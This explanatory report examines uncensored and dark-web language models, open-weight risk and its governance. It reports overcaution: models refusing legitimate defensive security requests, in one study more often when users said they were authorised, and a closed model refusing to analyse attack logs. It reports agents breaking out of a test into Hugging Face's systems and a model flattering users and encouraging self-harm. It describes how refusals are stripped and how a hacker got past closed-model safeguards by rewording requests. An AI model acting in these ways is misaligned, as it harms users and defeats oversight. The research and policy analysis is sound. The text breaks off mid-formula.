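# Unmoderated and Dark-Web Language Models: Whether They Are More Dangerous than Mainstream AI, and How They Are Governed

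## What unmoderated and dark-web models are

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, stories and software code. Most people use one through a mainstream service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. The company behind each service sets rules, can see what users type and can close their accounts. An unmoderated model is any language model used without a provider checking the requests or the answers. It might run on a laptop with no internet connection, or on a rented server. A dark-web chatbot is a product that its seller advertises to criminals as unrestricted. The name comes from the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software, but the term also covers such products advertised elsewhere.

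### Weights and the two layers of protection

Who controls a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns a request into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and, with some skill, change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users send their requests to computers that the developer or a partner runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and DeepSeek with R1.

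People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that restrict use. The report's scale of access has seven levels, from a model that no outsider can access to one released with everything needed to rebuild it. Making the weights downloadable is the step that matters most for misuse, because the developer can never recall the copies.

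Developers protect their models in two layers. The first is refusal training, which teaches a model before release to decline certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The results are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them. The second layer is deployment safeguards, which are separate from the weights and include filters that scan requests and answers, identity checks on customers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans. These safeguards only work if someone controls the user's access to the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can trivially switch off a filter published with it.

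Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models, reach a blunt conclusion in a joint framework. Once the weights are out, write Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. (A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data, which limits what the model knows rather than what it will answer.)

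In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because users have downloaded their own copies. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

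Someone other than the developer can sometimes oversee how an open-weight model is used, depending on where it runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between models run on people's own machines, on general cloud services, and through companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialised hosts know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but a home computer has no host to arrange it with. The person using a model also may not own the machine it runs on. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of open models running on internet-connected computers, and warned that criminals could take over such machines to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal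 misuse, researchers warn*.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

In late April 2026 a US counterterrorism research centre showed members of the House of Representatives some models that no longer refuse requests. One member, Andy Ogles, afterwards described the software as available on "kind of the black market". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that people download these models, and the tools for making them, from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, which are not black markets. People often confuse openly available models with black-market ones, and the distinction matters because the protections differ from case to case.

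| | Refusal training | Deployment safeguards | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model as released | In place | None, unless the user adds them | Nobody, if it runs on the user's machine |
| Uncensored version of that model | Removed or weakened | None, unless the user adds them | Nobody, if it runs on the user's machine |
| Jailbroken mainstream service | In place, but a prompt gets round it | In place, though they may miss the abuse | The provider |
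| Dark-web chatbot | Depends on the model behind it | Whatever the seller or the underlying provider applies | The seller, and the provider of any hosted model behind it |

A model run at home as its developer released it is unmoderated, but it will still refuse many requests. Tse and colleagues warn that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken these refusals, even when the person training the model doesn't intend this.

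10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses "uncensoring" for techniques that deliberately target the refusals trained into a model's weights, as opposed to external filters. One technique is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, counts as uncensored both models that have only had their refusals removed and models trained on harmful material to get better at producing it. The difference affects how much harm a model can do, because removing refusals lets it answer more questions but does not necessarily give it new knowledge.

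Few users have to do this work themselves. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A team near the top of that scale can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The largest models are a partial exception because running them takes far more computing power than a home user is likely to own.

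A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by phrasing the request as a poem. It doesn't change the model's weights. Skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But a jailbreaker is still using a provider's service, so the provider can notice, ban the account and patch the weakness. These measures don't restore the safeguards in an uncensored copy of a model.

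Dark-web chatbots are defined by how they are marketed. Sellers promise a model without limits and may not disclose which model the buyer will get. Kapoor and colleagues looked at dark-web advertisements for tools that find software flaws and could not tell whether the tools used open-weight models.

Some services fit none of these descriptions neatly. Venice.ai, a commercial company, sells access to both mainstream models and models it openly markets as uncensored, including one it commissioned from a well-known maker of such models. The uncensored models have had their refusals removed, but they run on a company's computers, where the company could in principle impose rules. 10a Labs found many kinds of software projects built on Venice's products, from coding assistants to at least one clone of a dark-web chatbot.

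### What people want from an unrestricted model

Privacy is the clearest reason to run a model at home, and it does not require an uncensored one. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members did not want to send code or personal data to a company. One used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words on the premises. Others ran models locally because an unannounced update to a commercial service had broken their work, or because it saved money. One member estimated that processing eight billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read) cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest commercial provider.

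Medical and legal work raises the same concern about confidentiality. Kapoor and colleagues single out healthcare and finance as fields where local use matters because the data is sensitive, and Bengio and colleagues list legal drafting and medical note-taking as tasks for which people adapt open-weight models. Refusals can also hinder this work, because a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is fatal uses much the same words as a poisoner would.

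Security researchers have the best-documented complaint about refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models while defending live computer systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of those for analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those for hardening systems against attack. Words such as "exploit" or "payload" nearly tripled the chance of a refusal. The models also refused more often when students explained that they were authorised defenders (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). The count is generous because it includes vague, unhelpful answers, and the three models tested date from 2024.

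People still make this complaint, though those models are gone. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of the security firm Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to live attacks. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (Begeek, 2026), a French news story, reports that some researchers have moved from American services to open models, including Chinese ones. A researcher told NPR that police may also want a model that will play the terrorist in a simulated attack.

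People also use uncensored models for fiction. Members of r/LocalLLaMA used them for horror stories and erotic role-play, and one likened a model with heavy safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut". People jailbreak mainstream services for similar reasons. In the survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 129 respondents had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its limits, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get particular information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene.

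Some people object to the refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, told NPR that a very small number of companies now decide what is acceptable, and this creates a "stifling intellectual climate".

It is hard to establish how these uses compare in volume with criminal ones. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that were built around uncensored models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by security tools and document processing at 16% each. 10a Labs labelled the other three-quarters ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Published code is also a poor guide to what people type in private.

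### Three senses of "more dangerous"

The claim that unmoderated models are more dangerous than mainstream ones can mean three things. It can mean that a single request to an unmoderated model carries more risk, counting both how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It can mean that unmoderated models cause more harm in total. Or it can mean that they add more harm beyond what other available tools already make possible. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as an invented example shows.

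Suppose a mainstream service receives 1,000,000 harmful requests. It answers 5% of them, or 50,000, and its monitoring stops half of the users who got answers before they act. That leaves 25,000 usable answers. In the same period, unmoderated models receive 20,000 harmful requests, answer 75% and stop no one, which leaves 15,000.

A harmful request therefore succeeds 75% of the time with an unmoderated model and 2.5% of the time with the mainstream service, which makes it 30 times as likely to succeed with the unmoderated model. The mainstream service still gives more usable answers in total. That order would reverse if the unmoderated models received 34,000 harmful requests instead of 20,000, or if the mainstream service answered 2% of harmful requests instead of 5%. Nobody can observe how many requests people make to models on private computers.

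Added risk depends on what the users would have done otherwise. If the unmoderated models vanished and all 20,000 requests went to the mainstream service, about 500 would succeed at its usual rate, so the unmoderated models add 14,500 usable answers. If a web search would instead have turned up the same material in 12,000 of the 15,000 successful cases, the models add at most 3,000. These figures are not a sensible measure of harm, because they count a clumsy phishing email and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one answer each.

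Kapoor and colleagues brought this way of thinking into the debate over open models under the name "marginal risk". They ask analysts to name the threat, establish how much of it exists without open models and what defences are already in place, and only then look for evidence that open models add to it. Analysts then assess how easily new defences could be built and state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own two trials of the method, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. Both judgements are from February 2024 and apply to the models of that time.

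In the August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Judging added risk one release at a time is also misleading, because each new model looks acceptable beside the slightly weaker one that anybody can already download, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can compound into a large one.

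## Three views of the danger

The dispute over open-weight models intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

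Some people think unmoderated models are worse than mainstream services because nobody can make them refuse requests, monitor how people use them or withdraw them. Others think mainstream services do more harm because far more people use them and their safeguards sometimes fail. A third group thinks open models add little to what criminals could already do, or that they make up for the damage by helping defenders and spreading power more widely. These are largely answers to different questions: how risky one request is, how much harm there is in total, and how much of that harm would disappear without open models. One person can therefore hold more than one of these views, as the security researcher Joshua Saxe does.

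### The case that unmoderated models are worse

The first of this case's four premises is that a model's refusals are easy to remove. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, write in a 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and at little cost, and that harmful abilities can then spread fast and irreversibly. The same researchers call open-weight systems the lifeblood of open research, so they are not hostile to openness.

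The second premise is that nobody is watching. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe says criminals who wanted to use the best closed models had to keep opening fake accounts as the provider closed old ones, and had to find prompts that got around the refusals. The provider also logged everything they typed. If anyone caught them later, the logs would show defenders their methods, goals and targets. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison built so that the guards can see into every cell. He thinks the risk of exposure helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

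Saxe thinks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, removed that risk. It was the first open-weight model that users widely considered capable of long agentic tasks, and an attacker can run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to models like this from their own servers, much as they already sell malicious software and stolen passwords.

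The claim that logging deters attackers is the least certain part of this account. Saxe infers it from how little attackers had used agents, and he gives no example of someone who held back for fear of the logs. Eight H200s are also out of reach for most home users, though Saxe expects compressed versions to need less hardware. A reader replying to the post wondered why criminals hadn't adopted DeepSeek's earlier V4 models in the same way, and suggested that large models are still hard to run privately and that hosting companies may monitor their customers.

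The third premise is that a release is permanent, so the developer of an open-weight model has to judge in advance what the model will do after strangers have retrained it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore wants auditors to have full access to a model before release, so they can retrain it to be harmful and measure the worst case.

The fourth premise is about capability, because the first three matter little if the model is too weak to hurt anyone. In *The Defender's Window*, a post from August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. OpenAI had begun that year to restrict its own models' hacking abilities to defenders it trusted, but other developers then released models with comparable abilities for anyone to download. Brockman warned that another model, which he didn't name, was due at the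 end of August and "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identified it as Z.AI's GLM-5.3, based on a link in the post.

In an accident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards switched off broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. Sebastian Mallaby, in *The OpenAI Shock*, takes this as a reason to crack down on open-weight systems. Tom Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains the connection: open-weight models will soon be capable of the same kind of hacking, somebody will strip their safeguards, and the accident shows what will follow. Uren still thinks an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models would be a mistake.

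People who study terrorism make a related case. Adam Hadley of the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a benchmark that measures how readily models help terrorists and how useful that help would be in practice. Both closed and open models did badly in the pilot, and the abliterated ones had almost no guardrails. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the research centre that showed such models to members of Congress, worries more about the tone of their responses than the information they provide. He told NPR that some of them respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could encourage an isolated person to go further.

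### What its holders want done

People who accept these premises recommend different policies. Mallaby wants a crackdown. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute list measures ranging from filtering hazardous material out of training data to releasing a model in stages, and they include the option of never publishing a high-risk system's weights. In his post, Brockman lists ten things companies should do to defend themselves, starting with commitment from management and an AI agent for the security team, and proposes no restrictions on open models.

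Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a middle position in a statement the company published on 27 July 2026. He writes that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he opposes banning American businesses from using them. He argues that a ban would protect AI companies from competition without stopping the attackers, since people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

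Amodei instead wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, with weaker models exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). He would use the results to judge whether open models are riskier. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might do so for biological weapons because they endanger China too. How much this differs from a ban depends on how strict the tests are. A strict enough test would stop developers from releasing the weights of any model whose safety depends on safeguards that anyone can remove.

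Saxe (2026) goes furthest in the other direction. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, he repeats that open models can be more useful to attackers than closed ones once somebody has removed their safety training and trained them for attack, but he argues that American companies should publish more open models. His position shows that a person can believe the whole case against unmoderated models and still oppose restricting them. His reasons are covered below, in the case for open models.

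### The case that mainstream services do more harm

The argument that mainstream services are dangerous starts with their reach. Anyone with a phone can use one, without buying hardware or knowing what model weights are, and the models behind them are still the strongest available. With so many users, even safeguards that fail only occasionally can allow a great deal of harm in total, as the invented example in the previous section showed. The argument also requires evidence that the safeguards do fail and that people who want to cause harm exploit those failures.

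Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case that supplies both. The security research group OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He was not an expert. He gave vague instructions, and the model looked up exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. He also edited his CV on the hijacked computer he used to launch attacks, which revealed his full name and where he had studied.

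He told the models that he was carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted. According to Uren, this worked because criminal hacking and legitimate testing look the same unless one knows the user's intent. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, the students really were authorised, but older models refused them more often when they said so. The two cases suggest that relying on a model to judge a user's honesty is a poor safeguard, since it can both help criminals and block legitimate testers.

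This hacker also counts against Saxe's panopticon argument. The provider's logs didn't deter him, and OALABS learned about him from files he left behind. But he is only one careless person, and attackers who took the logs seriously would be much harder to find.

Some of the harm blamed on mainstream chatbots doesn't involve a criminal. NPR mentions parents who accuse chatbots of encouraging children to hurt themselves. Nobody had to defeat a safeguard in those cases, and if the parents are right, the chatbot was dangerous because a young person used it every day. NPR also reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and make fake sexual images of children. The scandal over sexual images made with Grok began on a mainstream service too.

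OpenAI's own models, rather than a downloaded model, carried out the attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was responsible for them, and Brockman concedes that the company had underestimated what they could do. The Next Web points out that at the end of July, a few weeks before Brockman's admission, OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but adds that the timing doesn't prove a connection. Mallaby, who wants a crackdown on open weights, also concludes from the accident that an outside body should have stress-tested OpenAI's models first.

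This view implies that governments should concentrate on the companies that have the users. They can require a provider to submit to outside tests, look harder for abuse, protect young users and report what goes wrong. They can't enforce these requirements on a model running on someone's laptop. Uren doubts that forcing providers to add extreme guardrails would achieve much, and security workers' complaints about existing refusals give that doubt some support.

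There are good objections to this case. Providers have records of abuse on mainstream services, but abuse of a model run at home may leave none, so a count of known incidents will make mainstream services look worse than they are. And if criminals can switch to other models, blocking them from mainstream services may not reduce total abuse. Uren himself thinks the hacker could now get the same degree of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. OpenAI likewise says in a cybersecurity plan that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, because capable mid-tier systems already give them an advantage. This weakens any argument that depends on mainstream models being stronger, but the argument that they are easier to use still holds, at least for people who wouldn't bother to switch.

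### The case that open models add little risk

The defence of open models often begins with the question of added risk. Applied to hacking in 2026, with the evidence that defenders of open models offer, the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues look roughly like this:

1. Name the threat. Here it is a criminal of modest skill who uses an AI agent to break into a company's network.
2. Establish the risk without open models. The hacker in the OALABS case did this with closed ones. Saxe adds that a skilled and well-funded team could already break into any organisation it chose by traditional means.
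3. List the defences already in place. Secure logins and up-to-date software work against an attacker whatever model he uses. Monitoring and account bans work only against users of hosted models, and this is what an attacker escapes by downloading the weights.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm. Writing in July 2026, Saxe saw no sudden break. He cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as showing that AI had mostly improved existing tactics such as reconnaissance and deception.
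5. Ask how easily people can defend against whatever is new. The same models can find flaws for the owners of a system. Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his simple personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour or so. Owners of ageing systems that no longer receive updates can't expect the same.
6. State what remains uncertain. Nobody can count what people do with models on their own machines, and a month without a disaster says little about the next year.

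Much depends on the fourth step. The most interesting attempt at it is *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, which he partly reconsidered a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The first post discussed Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws caused alarm in April 2026. People had predicted a disaster if criminals got such a model. By the time Lambert wrote, GLM-5.3 was in his judgement as capable, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, attacks would have sped up but the world would have been more or less fine.

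Then, in what people in the industry called "Black October", a run of critical flaws was disclosed in widely used software, and reported hacks increased. Lambert largely stands by his earlier post but says he is nervous about it and notes that he is not a security expert. He now thinks "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry works with software. He also gives more credit to the AI safety researchers who predicted instability but not catastrophe.

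He still thinks finding a flaw is a long way from causing harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. A criminal would have to get victims to visit the site, and Firefox's developers could fix the flaw in the meantime.

One strength of Lambert's argument is that events can prove it wrong. But the October disclosures don't settle it, because defenders are often the first to find the flaws that are disclosed, so disclosures would also rise if AI were helping the defence. His first test was also very short, and an attacker may stay inside a network for months before anyone notices. Even then, the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

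It also tests only hacking. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. A good record in software would be little reassurance about biology, because software companies can send out a fix overnight.

### The case that they repay it

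Some defenders of open models accept that these models add risk but argue that the benefits are larger. Andrew Ng (2026), founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, uses the Hugging Face attack to make the point about defence in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He stresses that a closed model launched the attack, that a closed model then refused to analyse the logs, and that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. He compares AI to a hammer, which nobody can make entirely safe and which does good or harm depending mainly on how people use it.

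Using GLM-5.2 had two benefits in this example. The model did not refuse, and Hugging Face didn't have to send stolen passwords and attack data to another company. A provider could supply the first benefit by giving vetted defenders a more permissive model, and Brockman has invited security teams in his post to apply for one from OpenAI. But those defenders would still have to send their data to the provider. The example is evidence for open weights rather than for uncensored models. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as requests for detailed instructions for hurting oneself or others.

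Saxe also argues more generally that defenders stand to gain more than attackers from widely available AI. They greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. They have also been losing, which gives them a reason to adopt new tools quickly. He admits that the outcome depends on who adopts the tools and how fast, and a hospital with two IT staff may adopt them slowly. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers, and would rather test the question than assume an answer.

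Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, the tool for removing refusals, argues that restricting AI models would entrench existing power. He told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. In his view, restricting models would not make them disappear. Powerful people would still have unrestricted ones, and if nobody else did, he says, this would "lock in power structures forever". Unlike Ng, he defends uncensored models themselves, and he is working to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites remove the models people make with it.

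The comparison with a search engine is weakest on Hunter's main concern because, unlike a language model, a list of search results can't praise someone's plan. Open weights also spread power unevenly, since only people who can afford the chips can run the largest models in private.

A version of the argument about power also appears in mainstream policy debate. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center think tank, warns that export controls, releases to selected customers and heavy guardrails could concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies. It adds that trying to keep models from criminals may divert money and attention from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging.

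Saxe worries most about China's power. He argues that if American companies stop publishing strong models, people in democracies will build on Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine 80% of their AI use running on models under the indirect control of the Chinese state, with permission to execute commands on their servers. He thinks this danger dramatically outweighs the help that American open models would give to criminals, but his scenario is a thought experiment and he doesn't quantify either risk.

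The resulting policies have much in common. Their supporters would leave the release of weights largely unrestricted and concentrate on securing computer systems. Saxe would focus on mundane weaknesses such as exposed administrator pages, missing multi-factor authentication and software with known flaws. He would also make the strongest hacking abilities widely available through closed services, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

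### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone quoted above has something to sell or works for someone who does. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accuse it of wanting to ban cheaper rivals. Amodei replies that it has never advocated a ban. He does support tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argues for both on national security grounds, and both would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren repeats a single unnamed source's claim that leading labs or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban every three to five months.

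OpenAI has interests on both sides. It publishes some open-weight models and signed the letter defending them, but most of its business is in closed models. In his advice to defenders, Brockman recommends OpenAI's products by name, though he says competitors' tools would do as well. When he wrote it, the company was preparing to go public and, according to The Next Web, defending a valuation of $852 billion.

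Among those who favor openness, Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run any developer's models. Chinese developers need foreign customers to trust them. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.AI, said in a November 2025 interview quoted by Uren that being open was necessary "for people to use our models". Saxe argues that the best models should reach security vendors, and according to ChinaTalk he is a co-founder of the company Abundant Security and a former head of AI security at Meta.

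Removing safeguards is also a business. Webb Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports on Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its newest product in September 2026 was a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, launched within weeks of the original.

An argument can be right even if it serves the interests of the person making it, but statements people make against their own interests deserve more weight. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and Brockman admits that OpenAI misjudged its own systems. Both statements are more persuasive than either man's recommendations.

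### What the disagreement turns on

The first factual dispute is whether safeguards can last inside a downloadable model. If developers could build in protection that survived determined retraining, uncensoring a published model would take more than a few minutes, and much of the case against open weights would no longer hold. Amodei, despite his worries, says there may be promising methods for this.

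People also disagree about whether takedowns work. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers accept that nobody can recall a model, but they think halting downloads can still slow its spread. Saxe and Uren think the attempt to keep capable models from criminals has failed. A takedown could help defenders a lot if it gives them a few more months to fix their software, but very little if copies reappear elsewhere within hours.

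It is also unclear which services criminals use. Saxe predicts that they will avoid services that log them, but the hacker in the OALABS case used one. Better monitoring by mainstream providers would catch many criminals if most are like that hacker, but mainly beginners if the competent ones have already moved to private models. Its effect also depends on which models dark-web chatbots run on, since a seller who secretly relies on a mainstream service is exposed to that service's monitoring.

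*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Saxe and Lambert both think the gap is small, but they disagree about its effects on the world, and benchmark scores are little help in settling that disagreement.

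The last point concerns where recorded harm comes from, and the records are skewed toward mainstream services. Providers can search their logs and publish what they find, while the use of a private model becomes known only if the user is caught, boasts about it or leaves files behind. A long list of cases involving ChatGPT or Claude is therefore good evidence that mainstream services cause harm, but weaker evidence that they cause more harm than private models.

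## Can safeguards survive in a downloadable model?

Others share Amodei's hope that developers can build lasting protection into open weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past several years, but outside testers have usually broken them quickly and cheaply. The best results so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which seems to work for some subjects but not others.

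### Why refusal is fragile

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, from organic chemistry to the style of a bank's emails. Late in training, they teach it to refuse certain requests, using far fewer examples, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to remove or even to change much.

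Anyone who holds the weights therefore only has to undo the model's trained refusals, not teach it anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that calls the effect of late training a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath and that a little more training can bring back. Abliteration works for the same reason, and it leaves most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. An attacker can also try many alterations and keep the one that works best. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), one team used 2024 technology to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-weight model for less than $200.

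### What altered models will answer

Sokhansanj, of Drexel University, gave 50 unsafe prompts to each of 20 altered models, chosen from the thousands on Hugging Face, and to five unmodified models for comparison. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One of the unmodified models, a small one from DeepSeek, narrowed the gap by complying with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%. Size made no consistent difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others that were much larger.

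GPT-5 sorted each answer into one of six categories. Answers that gave only part of what the prompt asked for counted as compliance. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand, and GPT-5's labels matched 99.3% of them. This suggests the sorting was reliable, although Sokhansanj had also edited the prompts and written the category definitions.

The 80% figure covers more than dangerous help. Some prompts were requests for home drug synthesis or a phishing script aimed at elderly people, but others tested whether a model would break Chinese or European rules, and one was a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. Compliance rose from roughly zero to more than 75% in the category closest to ordinary crime, which Sokhansanj calls harmful instructions.

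Nobody checked whether the altered models' answers were correct, so a drug recipe that would never work counted the same as one that would. Only 2.6% of the responses were nonsense, but a fluent answer can still be wrong, and Sokhansanj did not measure the models' general abilities before and after the alteration. The test therefore doesn't support Sokhansanj's conclusion that attackers can remove refusals without giving up ability.

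### Twenty-one models under attack

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did measure general ability. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, including retraining on harmless data, retraining on openly harmful examples, and interfering with a model's internal activity as it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the one that made the model most harmful while keeping at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

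At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models. Every model's worst score was above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Retraining on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less.

When the researchers lifted the limit on how much ability a model could lose, one Qwen model became very compliant, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%. It would probably have been of little use to a criminal. Compliance figures alone, such as Sokhansanj's, don't show whether a compliant model is also competent.

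Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had already hardened against tampering. Only one had a clearly lower worst score, by 0.12, but its general score was about 18% even before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. The team then applied seven published defences. Two of them reduced the general scores of Llama models to 7% to 9%, and the attacks still drew harmful answers from those models. Four others made almost no difference.

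Some defences did work against a weak attacker. When the researchers allowed only a short retraining run with few harmful examples, one carefully tuned defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help against people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident or give up early, but it won't stop anyone prepared to train for longer.

Most of the models were small, with at most eight billion weights. In early trials, two larger ones were about as easy to break, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93. The study also covers only defences that try to make a model keep refusing, not those that try to leave it without harmful knowledge.

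### Training against the attacker

One of the hardened Llamas came from a method called TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It raised hopes at the time because it was the first to report strong resistance to many kinds of retraining. It works like this:

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, for instance one that suppresses knowledge related to biological weapons.
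2. The developer simulates an attack by retraining the model for 64 steps to recover what the safeguard took away. (A step is one small adjustment to the weights.)
3. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. A separate penalty discourages changes in how the model handles ordinary text.
5. The cycle repeats hundreds of times with different simulated attacks.

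In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

a · E[T(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

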